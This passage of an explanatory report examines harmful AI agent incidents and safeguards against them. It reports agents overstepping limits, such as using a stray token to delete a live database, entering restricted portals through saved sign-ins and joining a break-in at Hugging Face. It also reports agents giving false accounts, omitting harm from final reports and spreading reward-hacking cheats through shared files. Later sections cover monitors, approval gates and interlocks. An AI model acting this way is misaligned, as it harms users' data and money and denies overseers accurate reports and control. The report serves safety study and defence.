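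When he cancelled the command, 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes remained. Postgres Weekly (2017) reported that the company's backups were not working properly and that the last usable copy was six hours old. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

| | GitLab, 2017 | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
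|---|---|---|---|
| Who deleted the data | An engineer | An agent | An agent |
| Apparent reason | To restart stalled copying | Queries that returned nothing | To fix mismatched credentials |
| Source of the access | His job | The platform's normal setup | A token in an unrelated file |
| Permanent loss | 6 hours 40 minutes of changes | Apparently none | Apparently none |

The engineer did the most lasting damage of the three, so deleting the wrong database is a hazard that human workers posed too. The long-standing precautions are to separate the test system from the live one, store backups somewhere else and practise restoring them. Three features of the agents' cases may be new.

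### Borrowed keys, instant deletions and false accounts

An employee who lacks permission to do something usually asks for it. Some borrow a colleague's password, but few would search unrelated files for an access key and use it on a system they did not understand. Any who did would have to explain themselves to a manager.

A wide search is also much easier for an agent than for an employee. Suppose a company's computers hold 20,000 files and one contains a forgotten token. An employee who opened 30 different files a day would take more than two years to go through them all, while an agent can search them all with one command. Stray tokens have always been a danger if an intruder gets in, but now the company's own agent may find one and use it to complete a task.

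The missing pause is less clearly a new hazard. GitLab's engineer did not stop to check either, and when he had second thoughts, he saved less than 2% of the data. The difference at PocketOS was that an agent, which can decide on the spot to delete something, used Railway's API, which deleted data without a delay. Railway built the API for scripts, which delete something only where a programmer has written an instruction to delete it. People can also decide on the spot, but they mostly used the dashboard, where they had 48 hours to reconsider.

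After the GitLab outage, the engineer could explain what he had been thinking, and GitLab published his explanation. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as a confession, and the guess fits the facts. But a language model can write a plausible explanation from the record of a conversation whether or not the explanation matches what led to the action, so an investigator needs other evidence to confirm the account. In the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents recognised the harm and apologised in 21% of the cases where their reaction was known, but these apologies are also little help without such evidence.

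People also lie after accidents, sometimes to save their jobs, and a manager can consider what they stand to gain when judging their account. An agent's false statement may have no motive, as when Replit's agent gave a false answer about the rollback, though a true one would have helped everyone.

### What the catalogues count

Two deletions are too few to show how common such failures are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, and combines repeated reports of the same event. In 92 records, something went wrong without an adversary, and 87 of those events did real harm. Some involved robots or vehicles, not language models. Only five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed weaknesses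 involved real harm.

The registry's compilers stress that it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. It records 87 harmful failures, but nobody knows how many agents were running or for how long. The proportions within the registry also depend on which sources publish. Among records of generative AI systems that took an action themselves, 24% involve real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

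Real harm appears in 54% of the records of fully autonomous systems and 8% of the records of assistants. This gap may reflect how the events came to light rather than the difference in autonomy, because most of the assistant records are weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed before anyone was hurt.

The registry also provides little evidence of how well access controls work. For 390 of its records, the source has no information on whether any control worked or failed, and companies seldom announce that a control worked. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

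Zhong and colleagues' study of files has similar limits, because most of its 290 reports came from public complaints to software makers. Only 207 of the reports describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

In the study, the model's own errors contributed to 168 reports and gaps in the program around the model to 218, with many reports in both groups. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line interpreted as the user's entire home directory. A careless person could make the same mistake, but other failures have no close human equivalent. In 28 reports, the user's instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, so the agent carried on as if the user had never given it.

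### Rebuilding an incident beside a control

A news report may name a cause without anyone having tested it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI to do so. It treats each report as a claim that an agent doing an ordinary task causes harm because of a particular hazard in its surroundings. It then constructs two offline versions of the situation. The incident version contains the hazard. The matched control keeps the task and everything else but removes the hazard. For each model:

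effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The control runs are needed because an agent might cause the same harm without the hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident runs (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%), so the hazards raised its harm rate by 17.7 percentage points.

In the Replit replication, the agent works under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to a project file, testing and the live site share one database. The test program rebuilds the table of executives on every run, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. Agents wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

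This supports SaaStr's view that the shared database was to blame. The role of the tests is a reconstruction, but a reasonable one, because The Register reports that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a test without deleting a database. The result also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 further runs. The commercial products Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, stopped to ask permission because of the freeze.

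Language models did most of the work of finding reports and building replications, so the researchers added checks. A deliberately reckless script had to cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. A model from another company reviewed each build. To determine whether harm had occurred, the researchers used ordinary code that checked files, records and sent messages at the end of a run, without relying on the agent's own report.

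The study began with 253 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. After verification, 199 qualified because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and could be tested without specially training a model. The researchers built 108 replications of 96 of these incidents and ran each of five models three times in every version.

| Share of runs with harm | All replications | Matched controls | No attacker | Planted instructions, such as prompt injection | Unchecked authority |
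|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% | 43% |

These percentages measure how often current models fall into a known trap, not the chance that an agent will do harm on a working day. Every incident run contains a trap that an agent has already fallen into, while most office tasks contain none.

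Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced 96 of the 108 cases, or 89%. The five models reproduced only 57, or 53%, in the main runs. Another 39 needed older or weaker models, or changes such as more turns for the agent or a product detail missing from the report. They never reproduced the remaining 12, mostly because the reports leave out what led up to the harmful step.

Rebuilding the incidents is the weakest part of the method. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the incident recurred. A single replication is therefore weak evidence about its incident, but the difference between incident runs and controls across all 108 is too large to dismiss.

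Fewer of the old traps may work on newer models. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, while the other five models did so in 15% to 35%.

### Accidents without an attacker

Of the 199 qualifying incidents, 72 had done harm outside a laboratory, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. Security researchers have concentrated on a danger that seldom appears in the public record of harm. That record may undercount attacks, since a company notices an erased database at once but may never notice a stolen password. Attacks also often succeeded in one kind of replication, in which the user had installed a malicious tool and the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs.

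In the accidents, the agent usually did what its task called for and missed an ordinary hazard. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but its own text never identified the hazard before it acted. An agent that later recites the rules it broke, as Crane's did, may never have considered them at the time.

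In its final reports, Gemini 3.5 Flash also omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A company that relied on these reports would have missed the harm in more than half of Gemini's harmful runs.

The replications also tested how agents use saved sign-ins. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had entered government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In the replication of this incident, a browser still held a saved sign-in for the restricted part of a portal. The five models used it to enter in 14 of 15 incident runs and in none of the 30 control runs. A saved sign-in is a convenience for a person who knows which pages are off limits, but the agents treated this one as permission to enter.

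### Authority that nobody checks

Wang and colleagues call one cause "unchecked authority", meaning that an agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. They use the label only when no other cause fits, so it excludes agents that attacked the wrong database or disobeyed an order. In one incident, coding agents published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts.

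The category accounts for 27 of the 199 incidents and 21 of the 72 that did real harm. All five models did harm more often in replications of these incidents than in replications of incidents with planted instructions. The category is close to an introduced hazard, because the action becomes dangerous when the worker who would have asked first is gone. A new employee who wanted to put a company screenshot on a public site would probably check with someone, even if no rule required it. When an agent uses that employee's account, the website still treats it as an employee.

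The comparison can make human workplaces look better than they are, though, because the people and models who apply the label have to imagine a human process, and they may imagine a better one than the company had. At GitLab, for example, one tired engineer could erase the main database without anyone else's approval.

### A television series that people deleted

Human error causes some of the incidents reported as agent failures. A 2026 headline reported that an unsupervised AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues found the contradiction because they checked each incident against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation.

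Only two of the 253 incidents involved such a reversal. Another 76 needed smaller corrections, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, and seven remained unconfirmed. But anyone who had counted headlines would have recorded a human mistake as evidence against agents. An agent is easy to blame because it cannot object and because a story about an agent attracts more readers than one about a careless colleague.

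Companies can have an incentive to play down an agent's role in a failure. After an outage at Amazon's cloud service, journalists reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had caused it by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can make a bad choice that correctly configured controls would have blocked.

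### Would ordinary access management have been enough?

Amazon's explanation suggests that these may be old failures of access management with a new kind of user. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many readers of Crane's post blamed the user at least as much as the vendors. Security engineers have recommended since the 1970s giving every user and program only the access its task needs.

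The two deletions mostly support this view. A separate database would have protected SaaStr's records, and a token without access to the live volume would have protected PocketOS's. Replit and Railway responded by changing what an agent could reach or how quickly a deletion took effect, rather than waiting for a better model. In the replications, differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 incidents with real harm, and these are the causes that narrower access and required approvals address most directly.

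The low harm rate with controls in place is weaker evidence than it seems, because each control removes a hazard that somebody has already identified, usually after it did damage. PocketOS did not know what its token could do. Some of the defences that Wang and colleagues tested failed when the same action took a different form.

Access management also does little when the agent needs dangerous access to do its work. An assistant that sorts a user's mail has to be able to delete mail. In one incident, such an assistant lost the instruction to only suggest deletions and removed more than 200 emails. In another, an agent meant to send a small amount of cryptocurrency sent tokens worth about $441,000, apparently because it got the unit wrong. It had permission to make payments, so only a limit on the amount would have stopped it.

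The commercial products did worst in a replication involving files that Apple's iCloud had moved to its servers, leaving empty placeholders on the computer. In all six of their runs, Codex and Claude Code copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, and their check of the copies found nothing wrong. Any agent that reorganises files needs permission to move and delete them, so the remedy here is a way to undo the deletion.

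Zhong and colleagues found that the files an agent needs vary with the task and are hard to predict, so a fixed policy tends to allow too much access or block legitimate work. One Cursor user switched off the protection against deletions so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Ordinary access management would probably have prevented both database deletions and many of the other accidents, but it would have needed to be much better than what many companies get away with when people do the work. PocketOS could leave a powerful token in a forgotten file without trouble as long as nobody who worked there went looking for one.

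## Misconduct that spreads among agents, 2026

An agent that would never search for a forgotten token may still use one that another agent found and passed on. Limits that a company designs for each agent separately can fail to prevent this.

Agents can fail together because they are alike from the start, as copies of one model are, or because they change one another's behaviour. Suppose ten agents work in a payments office that caps each payment at $10,000, and one gets a $15,000 invoice past the cap by splitting it in two. If the agents share a log that shows the invoice as paid, the other nine may start splitting invoices too. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed the danger, because none of the nine would have split an invoice unprompted.

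### A cheat in the shared file

Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could fail honestly, report the faulty test, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

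When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents and gave them a shared file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, the statement that code passing the tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

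Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note below the accepted cheat reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate responsible.

When an agent's cheat is accepted, other agents learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Being told that cheating had been accepted encouraged agents to cheat even without an example. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which showed them how to pass but not that cheating was allowed.

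Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after it started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may overstate the neighbours' influence if some problems make any agent working on them more likely to cheat. The experiments that changed only the contents of the file are better evidence of cause.

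About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely than others to cheat on their next problem (70% against 32%). When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

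### When cheating dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat becomes common. Suppose each agent reads k pieces of work that passed the check. If exactly one of them is a cheat, the agent cheats with probability θ. If none is, it solves the task honestly with probability u. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing work by:

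R = k × θ ÷ u

Cheating dies out if R, the average number of new cheats that each cheat leads to, is below 1, and spreads if R is above 1. Suppose each agent reads five pieces of work and has a 10% chance of cheating after seeing one cheat. On tasks that agents solve honestly 80% of the time, R = 5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6. On tasks they solve honestly 20% of the time, R is 2.5, because there is less honest work to read and so more agents see each cheat.

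The formula assumes that agents pick their examples at random and never cheat without one, which was not true of Vaid's agents. But the effect of difficulty also appeared in the researchers' experiments, where each agent learned from the previous agent's passing work. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks, one kind of cheat became more common among agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after the agent that introduced it had left. The code comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive.

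### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway, through a service they all used to install software. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days on questions agreed with the company, which could redact their report.

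Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers.

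The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn about this scorer. METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the model found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into anything.

Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task. One justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and citing "peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the post as authorisation. Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected, and the first agent dropped the idea.

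It is unclear how much the agents corrupted one another. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade. Nobody has repeated the episode without a message board. Vaid's experiments isolate the influence of other agents, but the misconduct in them was much milder.

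The agents also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The company later found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate of attacks on infrastructure in the same test by a factor of more than 100.

### What people did at Wells Fargo

People also cheat together. For more than a decade, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the bank estimated that there might be as many as 3.5 million of these accounts. Managers wanted each customer to hold eight of the bank's products, and many employees could not meet their sales targets honestly. Accounts counted toward the targets whether or not anyone wanted them, and employees could see colleagues getting away with cheating.

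The agents in July were in a similar position, with tasks they could not do but might still get a score for. Misconduct that spreads through a workforce is therefore a hazard that agents share with the human workers they replace, though automation may change it enough to create a new one.

The clearest change is that misconduct spreads faster. Regulators fined Wells Fargo in 2016, three years after the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure there. On 11 July 2026, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the break-in rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the exchanges were. Anthropic's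 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

The number of participants is less remarkable, since Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people over the accounts, several times the number of agents that joined the break-in. But a bank needs years to hire that many employees, whereas OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents within days.

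Fear of dismissal for misconduct should have deterred the bank's employees, but many also feared dismissal for missing their targets. Agents have no job to lose, so that fear cannot deter them. In Vaid's audit experiment, most agents copied a teammate's cheating even after reading that the teammate had been penalised. In July, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Prosecutors often break up human conspiracies by offering leniency to the first member who confesses, which works only if members want to save themselves.

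Developers can penalise cheating during training, but Vaid cites research by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Some Wells Fargo employees called the bank's ethics line or spoke to reporters, and several said the bank fired them for it. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire one manager and pay him about $5.4 million. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or saw no way to do it. OpenAI found agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical, but they did not warn anyone.

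This silence may be easier to fix than the lack of deterrence. Vaid's instructions told agents what to do with a task they could not complete, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed them every time. A company can give each agent a way to reach a person and instructions on when to use it. However, Vaid's other models often cheated despite having the same instructions, and nobody has shown that agents would report one another in a case like the one in July.

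### Keeping agents apart

The most direct way to stop misconduct from spreading is to prevent agents from communicating. OpenAI thought it had done so, but any service that one agent can write to and another can read may become a channel. In early July the company rebuilt the shared service for security reasons. This happened to erase an earlier message board, but the agents had a new one within days. OpenAI is now isolating its agents more strictly.

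Anderson reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, so the problem is not confined to one developer. He adds that agents can go wrong together without exchanging messages if they all read the same harmful material, such as a page on a popular website.

Separating agents makes it harder for them to build on one another's work, which companies often want them to do. Separation is hardest to enforce where agents from different organisations interact. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can control the whole system only if it governs every agent in it.

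Warnings interfere less with the work. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent through ordinary messages, found that these ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the file already showed that the automated check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning, so an honest agent has to warn the others before the check approves it.

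### Smaller groups and mixed models

Limiting the size of a group caps the number of agents that can misbehave together, but it may not make each agent less likely to misbehave. When Vaid's agents had an empty file, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. In its formula, R depends on how many other agents' work each agent reads, so a company could limit that number instead of group size.

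In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues simulated identical agents that had to settle on one of two words. Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. If misconduct behaves similarly, a trial with ten agents may not predict what 1,000 will do.

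Removing the agents that started the misconduct may not end it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted the opinion and kept it after the 35 left. On another topic, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The study tested opinions rather than misconduct, but the result is a reason to restart the whole group after an incident and clear its shared files.

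Mixing models could limit the spread of misconduct if some of them resist it. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to cheat and showed its work to 14 other models. After seeing ten examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received the test results, it then cheated in 25% of those cases. Vaid, by contrast, found Anthropic's model more resistant than OpenAI's, but tested different versions and a different kind of cheating. A company would have to test the models on its own work, including what they do after they fail.

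### Checks that the agents cannot sway

Hu and colleagues also had separate AI agents check each program before release. Every checker reduced the number of cheats that got through, in several cases to nearly zero, but even the strictest ones rejected some honest work. Most checkers approved more cheats when they could see that the program had passed the original test. For the same reason, a second reviewer in a payments office should not see the first reviewer's decision.

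A check protects the other agents better if it also hides rejected work from them. In the example where R is 2.5, a checker that removed 80% of the cheats and no honest work would lower R to 0.5, and the cheating would die out. Vaid's reviewer left rejected cheats in the shared file, and Vaid says that removing them still needs to be tested.

Monitors can watch the agents' reasoning as well as their results. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so it may be worse at detecting new kinds of misconduct.

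Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. METR's investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if it had misled them.

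## Building interlocks for software agents

A monitor that is itself an AI model can mislead the people who rely on it. An interlock can be much simpler, such as a few lines of conventional code that refuse any payment above $5,000, regardless of how the agent explains its request.

Some laboratories already let agents run equipment behind interlocks. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls an instrument as a fallible operator and never as the safety controller. Code outside the agent should block any request beyond the permitted range before it reaches the hardware, and the instrument's existing protection should still be able to stop anything that code lets through. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers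 of material. Its commands pass through the same interlocks as those from the human operators' control panels, but the builders have not tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts to break it.

Offices rarely have protection of this kind in place, so a company that deploys agents has to build it.

### Six devices in software form

| Machine device | Software form | What it must be independent of | Hazard it addresses |
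|---|---|---|---|
| Locked guard | Deletions and payments that wait before taking effect | The agent that requested them | Permanent harm before anyone can react |
| Enabling switch | Permission that lapses unless a person renews it | The agent and any automatic renewal | Agents that keep working with nobody watching |
| Two-hand control | Two approvals for one action | The proposing model and the other approver | An error that a copy of the same model approves |
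| Speed limit | Caps on the number and total value of actions | Each copy's own count | Rapid repetition of a small error |
| Lockout | No passwords or tokens for live systems | The agent's instructions | Damage to the wrong system |
| Reset without restart | A separate command to resume work | The alarm and the agent's own notes | A fault that recurs, or work done twice |

A locked guard keeps people away from a saw until the blade stops. The software equivalent delays a drastic action. Railway delays deleting databases by 48 hours and now also delays deleting their backups, because the PocketOS agent's request had made the backups look unavailable, as Abdelwahab explains. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay. It also helps to remove the data from normal use at once, so that people notice it is missing while someone can still restore it.

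An enabling switch stops a robot when the worker holding it lets go. Similarly, a company can issue a software agent access tokens that expire after an hour unless a person renews them, so a forgotten agent loses its access. But frequent renewal is tiresome, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends saving users' "always allow" decisions permanently to prevent approval fatigue. A reasonable compromise is for a person to renew a set of permissions once a shift and approve only the most dangerous actions one at a time.

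A two-hand control makes the operator of a press hold down a button with each hand, so that neither hand can be under the press. The operator has to press both buttons within half a second of each other and release both before the next cycle. A loose office equivalent is to require two approvals for one payment, though this relies on two people's separate judgements, while the machine control keeps one person's hands out of danger. The rules for pressing and releasing the buttons also suit payments. Each approval should cover a single payment, with its exact amount and account number, and the first should expire if the second does not follow soon.

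Industrial robots move slowly while a worker inside the fence teaches them a new path. The equivalent for a software agent is a cap on how many actions it can take and how much money it can move in a given time. The payment system has to keep one count for all copies of the agent. If ten copies each count their own payments against a limit of $50,000 an hour, the company can lose $500,000 an hour.

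Before repairing a machine, workers disconnect its power and lock the switch. A company can similarly lock an agent out of a live system by withholding that system's passwords and tokens. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping these credentials in an account that the agent cannot use. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* argues that removing a dangerous tool is more robust than checking permission each time, because an agent cannot call a tool it does not have. Removing the tool is not enough if the agent has a command line. PocketOS's agent, for example, needed only a token and a general-purpose command.

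Lockout also includes releasing stored energy. For an agent, the equivalent of stored energy is any stray token, saved sign-in or scheduled job that still works after its official access is withdrawn. Somebody has to look for these, disable them and confirm that they no longer work.

Finally, resetting a machine's safeguard must not start the machine. Likewise, after staff clear an alarm, a payments agent should stay idle until someone gives a separate command. That person needs a reliable list of the payments already sent, which should come from the bank, not the agent.

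### Stop controls that leave actions running

Developers usually build agents with ready-made software kits called frameworks, which include controls for pausing and stopping. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six widely used frameworks. The tests used small fixed programs instead of AI models, so any failure came from the framework.

Five of the frameworks could ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, when a program requested several actions at once, the pause held back only the branch that needed approval. The other branches went ahead, so a person who rejected the plan was too late to stop them. Some frameworks also completed actions after the user had cancelled the run or a time limit had passed. When a run resumed after a pause, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated actions from before the pause, so a payments agent could pay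 a supplier twice.

Khan then ran real models on an unmodified framework, and actions got past the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, however, the models made one change at a time and the problem did not arise. A company could therefore use such a framework for months before discovering that some actions can bypass approval.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds all of a run's actions until the person decides, drops any the person rejects, carries out each action at most once and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. It blocked every failure in the tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each change.

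SoundGate protects only the paths that lead through it, just as the safety rails around the die-casting robot in 1984 did not protect people who walked through the gaps. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends placing controls as close to the equipment as possible, at a point that agents, scripts and people all pass through. In a payments office, that point is usually the bank's interface.

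### How long to hold a payment

Suppose an agent makes 400 payments an hour, each capped at $5,000, and a fault makes all of them wrong. The company needs ten minutes to notice, four to decide and one to disconnect the agent. In those 15 minutes the agent makes 100 payments, so the company can lose up to:

400 payments an hour × 0.25 hours × $5,000 = $500,000

This calculation works like the one for a light curtain's safety distance, but with money in place of distance. If 50 firms use the same defective agent and each takes 15 minutes to stop it, they can lose $25 million in total, though no firm would see that total in its own accounts. If the first firm to notice could alert the agent's supplier, and the supplier could stop it at all 50, every firm's agent would be stopped in roughly the time the quickest firm takes.

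The loss would reach $500,000 only if every payment were at the cap. If the average payment is $500, the agent normally moves about $50,000 in 15 minutes. A limit of $100,000 per 15 minutes would leave room for busy periods and reduce the maximum loss by 80%.

A holding period can reduce it to nothing. The company can recover every payment if:

holding period > detection time + decision time + cancellation time

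Cancellation includes disconnecting the agent and removing its payments from the queue. Suppose clearing the queue takes five minutes and payments keep going out on schedule until the queue is clear. Detection, decision and cancellation then take 20 minutes in total.

| Holding period | Wrong payments that leave | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $500,000 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | $500,000 |
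| 10 minutes | 67 | $335,000 |
| 15 minutes | 33 | $165,000 |
| More than 20 minutes | 0 | $0 |

A five-minute hold stops none of the wrong payments, because even the last one has left by the time staff finish. A better system would let staff freeze the whole queue with one command. Holding payments for a little over 15 minutes would then be enough, and staff could take the rest of the day to separate the right payments from the wrong ones.

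The hard part is detecting errors during the hold. Suppliers often report mistakes, but they cannot report a payment that has not arrived, so the company has to find errors itself, for instance by comparing the queued payments with its orders. If an auditor samples payments the next morning, the hold has to last until the auditor has finished. Suppliers who give their customers 30 days to pay would hardly notice a day's delay, but employees would if their wages were late.

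### Rules that software can enforce

A gate is a program that checks each action before it happens and either allows or blocks it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically which rules a gate can enforce, using an assistant that sends emails and money. One rule limits the total that any recipient can receive in a day to an amount *c*. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a payment of *v* only if:

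total so far + *v* ≤ *c*

A gate can enforce a spending limit because the violation would happen at a definite moment, when one payment takes the total past the limit, and the gate has all the information it needs by then. It can also enforce a rule that nothing goes out after the user withdraws permission.

A gate that can only allow or refuse each action cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent requests a payment, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come. Allowing the payment may break the rule, and refusing it may block a payment that someone would have confirmed. A system that holds each payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule.

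Other rules depend on meaning. To stop an assistant from emailing personal information to strangers, a gate has to detect personal information, which usually requires another fallible model. A stricter model misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate messages. Ray shows that a low miss rate can be guaranteed statistically, but sometimes only by blocking everything.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured the effect of simple gates in a simulated airline whose agents change and cancel bookings. The agents have a written policy to follow, but the booking system accepts any correctly formatted request. In 78% of a small model's failures, the booking record was wrong and there was no error message.

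The researchers added four gates, each a short program that checked a request against the booking and one policy rule. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. The gates made little difference in a simulated shop whose software already blocked forbidden changes.

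Nearly all the improvement came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It was right all 161 times it intervened. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, and staff would soon want to switch off anything that blocked legitimate work so often. If a gate crashed, it let the request through. That avoided false blocks in an experiment, but a payments office should follow ISO's rule for machines, which stops the machine if an interlock fails.

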